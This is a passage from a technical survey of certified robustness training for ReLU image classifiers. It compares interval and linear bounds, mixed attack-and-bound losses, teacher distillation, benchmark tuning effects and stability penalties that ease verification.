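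On CIFAR-10 with CNN5, smoothing accounts for only a small part of the improvement over IBP. Ordinary CROWN training already beats IBP by 7.8 points, so the tighter bounds train a better network even without smoothing, which adds another 1.75 points. On the much smaller network in the previous table, CROWN trailed IBP by a point at the same radius. The researchers expect tight bounds to matter more in deeper networks, where errors accumulate over more layers, and the two results are consistent with that.

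The success of RGS does not confirm that jumps were the problem either, because averaging gradients does not remove a jump. In the minimal network at w = −0.1 and σ = 0.1, most samples fall where CROWN's slope is 0 and the rest where it is 1. These slopes average about +0.16, while the slope of the averaged bound is −2.3, so RGS would push w towards the drop. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS cannot detect jumps in general. Its gains more likely come from smoothing the continuous part of the loss, or from some other benefit of noisy gradients.

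At large radii, CROWN with RGS does worse than plain IBP, by 0.7 points on MNIST and 3.9 on CIFAR-10. Starting from IBP-trained weights raises the results to 88.69% and 29.25%, slightly above the IBP networks that supplied the weights. But the networks that started from those weights trained for longer in total, and the comparison does not show what the same extra training with IBP would have achieved. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii make so many neurons unstable that only IBP's strong regularisation keeps the network verifiable.

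Training with CROWN and RGS takes far more computation than training with IBP, even when attacks are added to IBP. Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 took one hour on one GPU with IBP and just over three hours with MTL-IBP, the slowest of the methods that add attacks. CROWN with RGS took about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or roughly 350 GPU-hours for all 160 epochs. If the choice of network is open, CNN7 trained with IBP and attacks is a better option, since it certifies 63.24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.34% for the best network trained with CROWN. Training with tight bounds gets better results from a small network, so it is useful mainly when the application requires one.

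### Approximating a function with a tightly bounded network

Optimisation aside, a loose bound does not limit what a network can achieve if the network can be as large as necessary and an approximation is good enough. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance, there is a single finite ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every input box in the region. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the result also holds for every strictly tighter bound.

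A perfectly robust classifier that IBP can certify therefore exists whenever a continuous function separates the classes with enough room around each input. The theorem does not show that training can find this classifier, since it sets no useful limit on the network's size and gives no reason to expect gradient descent to reach the right weights. In the networks people actually train, the choice of bound may still determine how much accuracy is possible.

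### Computing a function and bounding it exactly

The answer changes if the network must compute a given function exactly and its bounds must equal the true range on every input box. These results concern piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2022 that IBP fails this test even for |x|. The obvious network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], IBP bounds each term by 1 and returns an upper limit of 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. Their theorem proves that IBP also fails for every other ReLU network that computes |x|. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, because a network that computes almost |x| can have almost exact bounds.

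The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for |x|. Its upper lines for the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which sum to 1. Baader and colleagues worked out which functions each relaxation can bound exactly, given a suitable network.

| Relaxation | One input, never decreasing or never increasing | One input, convex | One input, any piecewise linear | Several inputs, convex and increasing |
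|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | see below |

IBP can find the true range of an increasing function of one input because a network can represent the function as a sum of increasing steps. Every step is lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' minimums and maximums gives the true range. In |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two terms reach their maximums at opposite ends, so adding those maximums can overestimate the range.

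A tighter relaxation can also give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute a given function. Baader and colleagues consider single-layer networks for a convex function with n linear pieces. Each of the n − 1 bends comes from one ReLU, which can open to the left or right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, while CROWN with the lower line fixed at zero is exact for only one network of the corresponding form. For 11 pieces, that is 1,024 networks instead of one. They suggest that having more such networks might make training more successful if the optimiser could reach them, but they did not test this.

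With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails for a function as simple as max(x, y). A network can compute it as y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the triangle's upper line gives

max(x, y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

No other finite network avoids the problem. The maximum bends along the diagonal x = y. Near a suitable point on the diagonal, every ReLU in the network stays on, stays off, or switches exactly on the diagonal. Baader and colleagues show that near such a point, a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y) can replace the whole network without loosening the bounds. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is the one above, whose bound is not exact. The margin in the worked example equals 2.5 − x₁ − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), so it contains the same kind of bend.

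But the theorem does not explain the accuracy lost in certified training. The patch may be tiny, and the argument gives no minimum error on boxes of the size that matters in practice. Certification also needs only a positive bound around each data point, which is a much weaker requirement than an exact bound on every box.

### Several neurons and rewritten networks

A joint constraint solves the problem with max(x, y). Since x is at most 1, the neuron's output h = ReLU(x − y) satisfies h ≤ 1 − y, so h + y ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this constraint to bound the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1], taking two at a time. The constraint involves only one unstable neuron but also uses y, like the earlier constraints on a neuron's individual inputs. kPoly considers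 only unstable neurons, so its bound stays at 1.5.

Multi-neuron relaxations can also give loose bounds, as a counterexample by Mao and colleagues shows. The first layer of their network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over all the pairs the first layer can output is 1. Every convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0. A relaxation that treats one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons of the layer it considers together.

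Multiplying the output by a constant makes this error as large as desired. Relaxations that span several layers also fail if they cover at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the network's depth. When layers that only copy their inputs are added between the two halves, such a relaxation cannot cover both at once.

Rewriting the network can remove the error. Mao and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network and any one input set bounded by flat faces, an equivalent network exists whose layer-by-layer multi-neuron bounds are exact. They construct it by adding a few neurons that clip the output to its true range. In the counterexample, f is never below 1 on the input set, so replacing the output f with 1 + ReLU(f − 1) changes nothing there and raises the lower bound to 1. But this requires knowing the true minimum, which the verifier was supposed to compute, so the researchers describe the rewriting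 as impractical.

They also contrast the theorem with an impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, which says that no network for max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box. The difference in scope weakens this contrast, because the theorem rewrites the network for a single input set. On a single set, clipping works for IBP too: the lower bound of 1 + ReLU(f − 1) is 1 however loose the interval for f is. The max(x, y) example is better evidence of a real difference, because the joint relaxation of the ordinary network is exact on every box, and no network achieves this with the triangle relaxation.

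Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may therefore be more effective, but they leave the experiment to future work. Such training would face the same optimisation problems as training with CROWN, and its bounds would take even more computation.

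## Should the training bound be sound?

Tight bounds are slow to train with and hard to optimise, while IBP's loose bounds lower accuracy. One alternative is to give up soundness during training. The final proof of robustness is still valid, because it comes from running a verifier on the finished network and doesn't depend on the loss used in training. Most of the best current methods for ReLU networks therefore combine interval bounds with attacks. At small perturbation radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, networks trained this way can be certified on far more images than IBP-trained networks. At larger radii the gains are slight, and most of them disappear when older methods are carefully tuned.

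### The risk in an unsound loss

An unsound verifier may certify a network that has adversarial examples, but an unsound training loss can't, because nobody relies on it for a proof. If the loss is too optimistic, training may leave adversarial examples in place or produce a network that is too hard to verify. Either failure shows up as low certified accuracy when the network is verified. A loss that is too pessimistic is also a problem because it can shrink weights unnecessarily, as IBP training did to w in the worked example, where the label was already safe.

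Even the IBP training of Gowal and colleagues was not strictly sound, because it mixed the certified loss with the ordinary loss. At w = 0, where the IBP bound is exact, an equal mixture is about 0.28, below the true worst-case loss of 0.47. Newer methods replace the ordinary loss with the adversarial loss, which is closer to the worst case.

The adversarial loss alone is not enough, because verifiers can prove very little about adversarially trained networks. A mixed loss needs the interval bound to keep the network verifiable.

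### Averaging an attack and a bound

Let m be the margin at the input an attack has found, and L the IBP lower bound. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. With one rival class, this is

(1 − α) ln(1 + e^(−m)) + α ln(1 + e^(−L)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. CC-IBP averages the margins first and applies the loss once:

ln(1 + e^(−M)), with M = (1 − α)m + αL.

In the worked example, m = 0.5 and L = −1.5. For α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 1.09 and CC-IBP gives 0.97. For the same α, CC-IBP's loss never exceeds MTL-IBP's, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins.

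Both are expressive losses, a term that De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024. As De Palma defines it, an expressive loss has a parameter α with these properties:

- At α = 0 it equals the adversarial loss, and at α = 1 the certified loss.
- For every α in between, it lies between those two losses.
- It changes continuously with α and increases as α grows.

A small training problem shows the effect of α. Suppose we train only the weight w of the worked example, on two inputs. One is the origin, whose label should hold on the whole box of radius 1. The other is the point (0, 3), which belongs to the rival class and has only an ordinary loss. The network labels this point correctly if w is above 0.83. The table shows the w that minimises the sum of the CC-IBP loss for the box and the ordinary loss for the point.

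| α | Trained w | True minimum margin on the box | IBP bound | Label of (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IBP) | 0.825 | 0.50 | −1.15 | wrong |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.18 | −2.14 | right |
| 0 (adversarial) | 1.39 | 0.11 | −2.28 | right |

Plain IBP training produces a network that misclassifies the point, and IBP still can't certify the box. At α = 0.1, the network classifies the point correctly and is robust on the box. Its IBP bound is far below zero, but branch-and-bound proves the label with the same two splits as before. Adversarial training also succeeds here, because two splits are enough to check any network with two hidden neurons exactly. With thousands of unstable neurons, branch-and-bound can finish only if most branches end early, which requires fairly tight bounds.

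The best α depends heavily on the radius. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, and for Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, 0.003. Such small weights still matter because interval bounds are very loose on networks that are close to adversarially trained. If the attack leaves a margin of 2 and the IBP bound is −200, α = 0.01 gives M = 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02, so a 1% weight on the bound is enough to cancel the attack margin.

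In practice, the losses often don't meet the definition. At ε = 2/255, De Palma runs the attack in a box of radius 2.1ε. The adversarial loss may then exceed the true worst-case loss on the original box, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### Small boxes and split networks

SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, uses IBP to bound the margin on only part of the input box. To choose that part, it runs an attack and moves the point it finds inwards until a box of radius τε around the point fits inside the full box. In the worked example with τ = 0.1, the smaller box runs from x₁ = 0.8 to x₁ = 1, and IBP gives a bound of 0.3 instead of −1.5. For w up to 1, the bound is 0.5 − 2τw, which equals CC-IBP's M when α = τ. The two methods differ in deeper networks, but SABR's loss is also expressive, with τ in the role of α.

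The smaller box leaves out nearly all of the allowed inputs, so SABR relies on the attack to find the right region. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR also shrinks the interval at each ReLU by a constant factor, so the bound may not hold even on the smaller box.

TAPS cuts the network in two. IBP carries the input box through the front part to get a box of intermediate values, and an attack searches that box for the point where the rear part gives the lowest margin. The box is too large, which makes the result too low, but the attack may miss the worst point, which raises the result, so the two errors partly cancel. In the version of the worked example that computes the two class scores separately, IBP gives −3.5. If TAPS cuts that network after the hidden neurons, a perfect attack returns −1.5. This is still too low because the intermediate box contains h₁ = h₂ = 2, which no input produces.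 STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's smaller input box.

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) had already run attacks inside an over-approximated set of intermediate values. TAPS connects the gradients of the attack and the bounds, so the attack's result can also change the weights in the front part of the network.

IBP-R keeps the adversarial loss and adds a penalty for unstable neurons. A neuron with IBP bounds l < 0 < u adds −ul to the penalty, twice the area of its triangle relaxation, and a stable neuron adds nothing. In the worked example, each hidden neuron adds 4. The penalty works well at small radii, but the best published IBP-R result on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 27.55% certified accuracy, well below plain IBP's.

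### What the mixture gains

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues tuned each method and used it to train the same seven-layer network. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The last column is the share of images that neither the attack nor the verifier resolved. As in their MNIST experiment, the certified figure for PGD is extrapolated from the first ten images.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified | Undecided |
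|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 0.17% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 1.35% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 1.88% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28% |
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72% |

MTL-IBP gains about 11 points of ordinary accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy over IBP. Its certified accuracy also exceeds the IBP network's accuracy under attack, so the MTL-IBP network is certainly robust on more of these test images. The same holds on Tiny ImageNet, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 27.73% and the IBP network's accuracy under attack is 19.84%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the comparison is inconclusive because the corresponding figures are 35.41% and 35.48%.

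The gain at small radii depends on having a complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 with published settings and checked them with CROWN alone. It certified 53.21% of images for plain IBP, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. With complete verification, the original MTL-IBP and SABR networks had reached 63.24% and 62.84%. A loss closer to the sound bound is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only a fast verifier.

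### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

De Palma trained the student networks described earlier with CC-Dist, his 2026 method for passing on some of an adversarially trained teacher's accuracy. CC-Dist is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

The student imitates the teacher's features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The teacher computes its features on the unperturbed training image. The student computes its own features at the attacked input, along with IBP bounds on each feature over the whole box. For each feature, CC-Dist then forms a short interval whose ends lie a fraction α of the way from the student's value at the attacked input to the lower and upper bounds. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of that interval.

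Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's feature at the attacked input is 1.2, and that feature's IBP interval is [0, 9]. With α = 0.01, the short interval is [1.188, 1.278], so the penalty is 0.278², or about 0.08. With α = 0 the penalty would be 0.04, and with α = 1 it would be 64. The full loss is the CC-IBP loss plus 5/n times the sum of these penalties, where n is the number of features, usually 512.

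De Palma trained each method six times. The table gives averages.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
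| | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |

Ordinary accuracy rises in every row, by 1 to 2.5 points. Certified accuracy rises by 0.6 to 1.2 points at the small radii, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. At 8/255 the difference is 0.16 points and the intervals are ±0.50 and ±0.39, so there is no clear gain. On ImageNet 64×64, both methods reach more than twice the 6.13% certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues reported for IBP.

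De Palma chose CC-Dist's teacher by how well its student performed on the test images. CC-IBP has no teacher to choose, so this gave CC-Dist an extra chance to benefit from luck. But adding the same teacher to MTL-IBP raised its certified accuracy at 2/255 by a similar amount, from 63.21% to 64.09%, so selection is unlikely to explain all of CC-Dist's gain.

The teacher must be robust. With a normally trained teacher, the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 reached only 62.52% certified accuracy, less than CC-IBP without a teacher. A more accurate teacher doesn't necessarily help. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger teacher, PreActResNet18, had 50.90% ordinary accuracy, compared with 47.18% for the usual one, but its student had lower ordinary and certified accuracy. The larger teacher had trained for fewer epochs, so this result is preliminary.

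The penalty's benefit seems to come from imitating the teacher rather than from using interval bounds to limit how far the two networks' features can differ. At 2/255, De Palma also trained a student with the CC-IBP loss while matching the teacher's features only on unperturbed images. Its certified accuracy was 64.50%, compared with 64.60% for a single CC-Dist network.

Training CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 17% longer than training CC-IBP, including the time to train the teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, where the teacher needs a longer schedule, the increase is nearly 70%. Verifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 also takes longer, an estimated 30 hours compared with 20 for CC-IBP.

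### Imitating the teacher's probabilities

A simpler use of the teacher, AD-CERT, comes from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The student learns to match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. The loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α × (IBP loss),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher plays no part in the interval bounds.

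For a fixed attack, the gradient of the KL term is the same as in adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Ordinary labels put all the probability on the correct class, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The teacher's probabilities instead set a finite target margin, which is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, when there are two classes and the teacher gives the correct one 80%. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they do not test that explanation separately.

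AD-CERT is further from soundness than CC-IBP. Its KL term isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the mixture is not an expressive loss in the formal sense. In practice, α still controls a similar trade-off. As Melis and colleagues lowered α on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

AD-CERT's reported certified accuracy is 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. Single CC-Dist networks had already reached 64.60%, 35.52% and 27.88%, with ordinary accuracy 1.4 to 3.7 points higher than AD-CERT's. In a second experiment at 8/255 with the same hyperparameters, AD-CERT reached 35.60% certified accuracy, which would put it less than 0.1 points ahead of CC-Dist.

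Melis and colleagues also ran CC-Dist in their own setup, where it certified only 59.80% of images at 2/255 and 23.57% on Tiny ImageNet, 5.4 and 4.1 points less than AD-CERT. But they used hyperparameters chosen for AD-CERT and a different teacher from De Palma's, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. At 2/255 the CC-Dist network also withstood AutoAttack on more images than AD-CERT (69.97% against 68.38%), so it may be just as robust but harder to verify. These results are stronger evidence that CC-Dist is sensitive to its settings than that AD-CERT is 5 points better.

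### Progress or tuning?

Researchers often compare a new method with results copied from older papers, which used different schedules, verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. They implemented the methods in one library, tuned each one and strengthened regularisation where networks had overfitted. They also corrected batch normalisation errors in earlier code. For example, when a batch was too large to process at once, some code computed the statistics separately for each part.

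The next table shows how this changed MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP in certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Lead in earlier papers | Lead in CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 points | 0.11 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.10 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

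Most leads of half a point disappear, but the two large leads remain. CTBENCH thus supports the claim that mixed losses beat IBP on natural images at small radii. It gives little reason to prefer them on MNIST or at a radius of 8/255 if only certified accuracy matters.

Some of the improvements in CTBENCH raise one measure of accuracy but lower another. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 1.2 points higher than in the original paper, but its ordinary accuracy is 1.3 points lower. Comparing single networks can't show whether the method improved or was merely tuned to a different compromise between the two.

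The trade-off curves of Kaulen and colleagues can show this. To find them, they ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark, with an optimiser choosing the learning rate, schedule, loss weights, attack settings and other hyperparameters. To save time, they scored each network with fast incomplete verifiers during the search, then ran a complete verifier only on the networks on the resulting curve.

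They then merged the curves to see which methods produce the best networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute networks to the merged curve. SABR is generally better for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255 all four methods tested contribute, including plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, which do best where ordinary accuracy is high. The differences at that radius are small along the whole curve.

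CROWN-IBP gained the most from tuning at 2/255. In CTBENCH it had 67.60% ordinary and 57.11% certified accuracy, whereas Kaulen and colleagues found a network with 76.33% and 60.94%. This cuts MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy from 7.3 points to 3.6. They attribute much of the older methods' gains to mixing in the ordinary loss, which later work had dropped. The tuned CROWN-IBP also bounds each margin separately, while CTBENCH used the faster version with loss fusion. About half of attacks' apparent advantage over a valid bound at this radius was therefore due to poor settings or a faster implementation.

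The next table lists recent results, with ordinary accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. The IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP figures are from Kaulen and colleagues' tuned networks. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages, and the AD-CERT figures are single results.

| Dataset and ε | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 94.00 | 98.75 / 93.55 | 98.66 / 93.73 | – | 98.85 / 93.98 |
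| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

On Tiny ImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP certifies more images than either method with a teacher, and tuned SABR beats AD-CERT on both measures. On MNIST, plain IBP matches AD-CERT's certified accuracy. At 8/255, all five methods are within a percentage point of each other, well below the 40.39% that networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit have reached. The comparison isn't exact, because the groups used different verifiers and time limits. Even so, these results contradict the claim by Melis and colleagues that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network in every setting.

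Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and some of the original scores turned out to have been lucky. They count only differences larger than 0.5 points. By this rule, AD-CERT's leads of 0.01 to 0.48 points over the best earlier results are all ties.

The search may also have discarded networks that branch-and-bound would have ranked highly. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the curve at 8/255, the fast verifiers and branch-and-bound gave nearly the same ranking (rank correlation 0.98), but at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. MTL-IBP's true curve at 2/255 may therefore be better than the one the search found.

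All the figures in the last table share a more serious problem, which is that researchers in this field usually choose hyperparameters by their results on the test images. This favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images for tuning instead. The new curves were worse than the old ones everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these methods work on new images. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, unless the final networks were trained on the full training set.

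Tuning on the test set is unlikely to explain an 8-point lead over IBP, but it could easily explain a half-point lead. De Palma's teacher adds 0.92 points of certified accuracy to CC-IBP at 2/255, and Kaulen and colleagues' tuned MTL-IBP network is about a point above the same CC-IBP baseline without any teacher. Nobody has tuned CC-Dist or AD-CERT with the same 300-trial search, so it is unclear how much a teacher would still add to a well-tuned method.

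## How else can verification results guide retraining?

Besides a final bound, a verification run shows which neurons are unstable, which input regions took longest to prove and, sometimes, a counterexample. Researchers use this information to retrain or repair networks, and some start with architectures that are easier to bound.

A proof applies only to the weights the verifier checked. Training can still end with a proof if the property covers a fixed input region, such as every state of a controller within given limits. The training program can divide that region into boxes and stop once the bound is positive on all of them. For image robustness, the boxes around training images don't cover the test images, so training can only raise the chance that a later verification succeeds.

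### Penalising unstable neurons

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases a complete verifier has to check. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore add a penalty for instability to the training loss. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

It is close to 1 if l and u have opposite signs and their product is large in magnitude, and close to −1 if the neuron is clearly active or inactive. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, so a neuron that looks stable during training is stable, but some stable neurons look unstable. In the third layer of MNIST networks, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by up to 128.5%, and a slower variant overestimated it by up to 36.8%.

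The tanh flattens out for very unstable neurons. Each hidden neuron in the worked example has l·u = −4, which gives a penalty of 0.995. The slope there is about 1% of its maximum, which occurs at l·u = −1. The penalty therefore acts mainly on neurons that are already close to stable. IBP-R's penalty, −u·l, does not flatten out.

Xiao and colleagues made the weights sparse before adding the penalty, because an exact solver runs faster when each constraint has fewer variables. The table shows the results on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

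| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| … with a penalty on absolute weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| … and small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| … and some ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| With the stability penalty | – | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour each, while the other rows used a limit of 120 seconds. Sparsity accounts for most of the improvement. The stability penalty then made verification about 13 times as fast at this radius, and Xiao and colleagues report speedups of 4 to 13 times overall.

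The penalty shortens the verifier's search but does not directly raise the bound on the margin. At ε = 0.3, the verifier proved 80.68% of images robust, whereas Gowal and colleagues soon reached 91.95% with IBP training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 20.27% with the penalty and 32.04% with IBP.

### Keeping activations consistent

A stability penalty depends on the radius used to compute l and u, and a network that is mostly stable at one radius may not be at another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, encourage stability without computing bounds. Their method has three steps:

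- Search the input box, as an attack would, for the input at which the neurons behave least like they do on the original image.
- Measure the similarity of each hidden layer's neuron inputs on the two images by the cosine of the angle between them, and give layers with fewer neurons more weight.
- Train the network to classify the original image correctly while raising these similarities and keeping its output probabilities close on the two images.

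The cosine is only a rough substitute for counting sign changes. If a layer's neuron inputs change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the cosine is 0.9998, but the second neuron has switched off. The search can also miss inputs at which a neuron switches, so the loss doesn't guarantee that any neuron is stable.

Even so, the method worked well in the experiments. The next table shows the share of 1,000 MNIST images that α,β-CROWN proved robust, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The small network has about 160,000 parameters and the large one 1.9 million. All training used ε = 0.3. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

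| Training | Small network, ε = 0.2 | Small network, ε = 0.3 | Large network, ε = 0.2 | Stable neurons, large network, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.7% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| TRADES | 89.5% | 29.4% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| ReLU stability | 79.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Consistency | 92.2% | 60.1% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| Stability and consistency | 88.4% | 79.4% | 88.5% | 78.9% |

On the large network, combining the two penalties nearly doubled the share of images proved robust, compared with the consistency penalty alone. Compared with the stability penalty alone, the combination lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.5 points on the large network and 3.5 points on the small one. At the larger radius, ε = 0.3, α,β-CROWN could not prove any images robust on the large network trained with the consistency penalty alone, although 52.5% of the network's neurons were stable and it withstood PGD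 attacks on 91.9% of images.

The comparison leaves out IBP training, the strongest rival on MNIST. Liu and colleagues object that IBP takes too long to train, but they trained their own networks for 400 epochs with an attack inside the loss. Gowal and colleagues found that an epoch of IBP took less than half as long as one of adversarial training. The results make a good case for consistency over adversarial training when proofs matter, but they do not show that it can replace certified training.

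### Surrogate models

Instability also slows down optimisation. Engineers sometimes replace a function that is unknown or slow to compute with a neural network, called a surrogate model, and then use a solver to find the input that minimises the network's output. This is the same kind of problem as finding the minimum margin, but the solver must find the exact minimum, whereas a robustness proof needs only a positive lower bound.

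Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, starts from the way a mixed-integer solver represents an unstable ReLU. A variable a is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and the output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  and  h ≤ u·a.

To get a quick bound, the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The relaxation is therefore as loose as it is in verification, and it gets looser as the range between l and u grows.

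Tsay proposes three penalties. The first is the total width of the neurons' input intervals, and the second discourages unstable neurons. The third is the gap between the network's output at each training input and the lowest output the relaxation allows there. In the worked example, the margin at the origin is 2.5, and the triangle lines over the box of radius 1 allow a margin as low as 0.5 there, so the gap is 2.

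The third penalty requires solving a linear program for each training input. The solution also provides dual variables, which measure how much the optimum would change if a constraint moved. These variables give the gradient, which treats l and u as fixed even though they depend on the weights. Adding the width penalty approximately accounts for that dependence.

Tsay reports that the penalties reduced solving time by up to four orders of magnitude, while accuracy stayed competitive, in experiments on standard test functions and a planning problem under uncertainty. If the solver finishes, it has proved that its minimum is correct for the surrogate, but not for the function the surrogate replaces. The experiments don't show whether the same penalties would help with image classifiers.

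### Loose bounds and real counterexamples

When a verifier cannot prove a property, the linear program behind its bound still returns the input with the lowest relaxed margin. Liu and colleagues describe checking whether this counterexample is real or comes from over-approximation.

Running the network on the input shows whether a counterexample is real. For the worked example's box around the origin, the triangle relaxation can return x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with both hidden outputs at 1.5, giving a margin of −0.5. At that input, the real network has hidden outputs of 1 and a margin of 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious. Adding the input to the training data would achieve little because the network already classifies it correctly. Ruling out the counterexample requires a tighter relaxation or training that makes the network easier to bound.

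The box around (0, 1) contains a real counterexample. At (1, 2), the first hidden neuron outputs 3, the second outputs 0, and the margin is −0.5. No tighter bound can help here, so the weights have to change. (The specification could also be wrong, if the correct label really does change at that point.)

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses spurious counterexamples to decide where to add detail. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons to produce a smaller network that over-approximates the original, then verifies the smaller one. If verification produces a spurious counterexample, the method splits merged neurons back apart to rule it out. This made the verifier Marabou significantly faster in most experiments, without changing the original network's weights.

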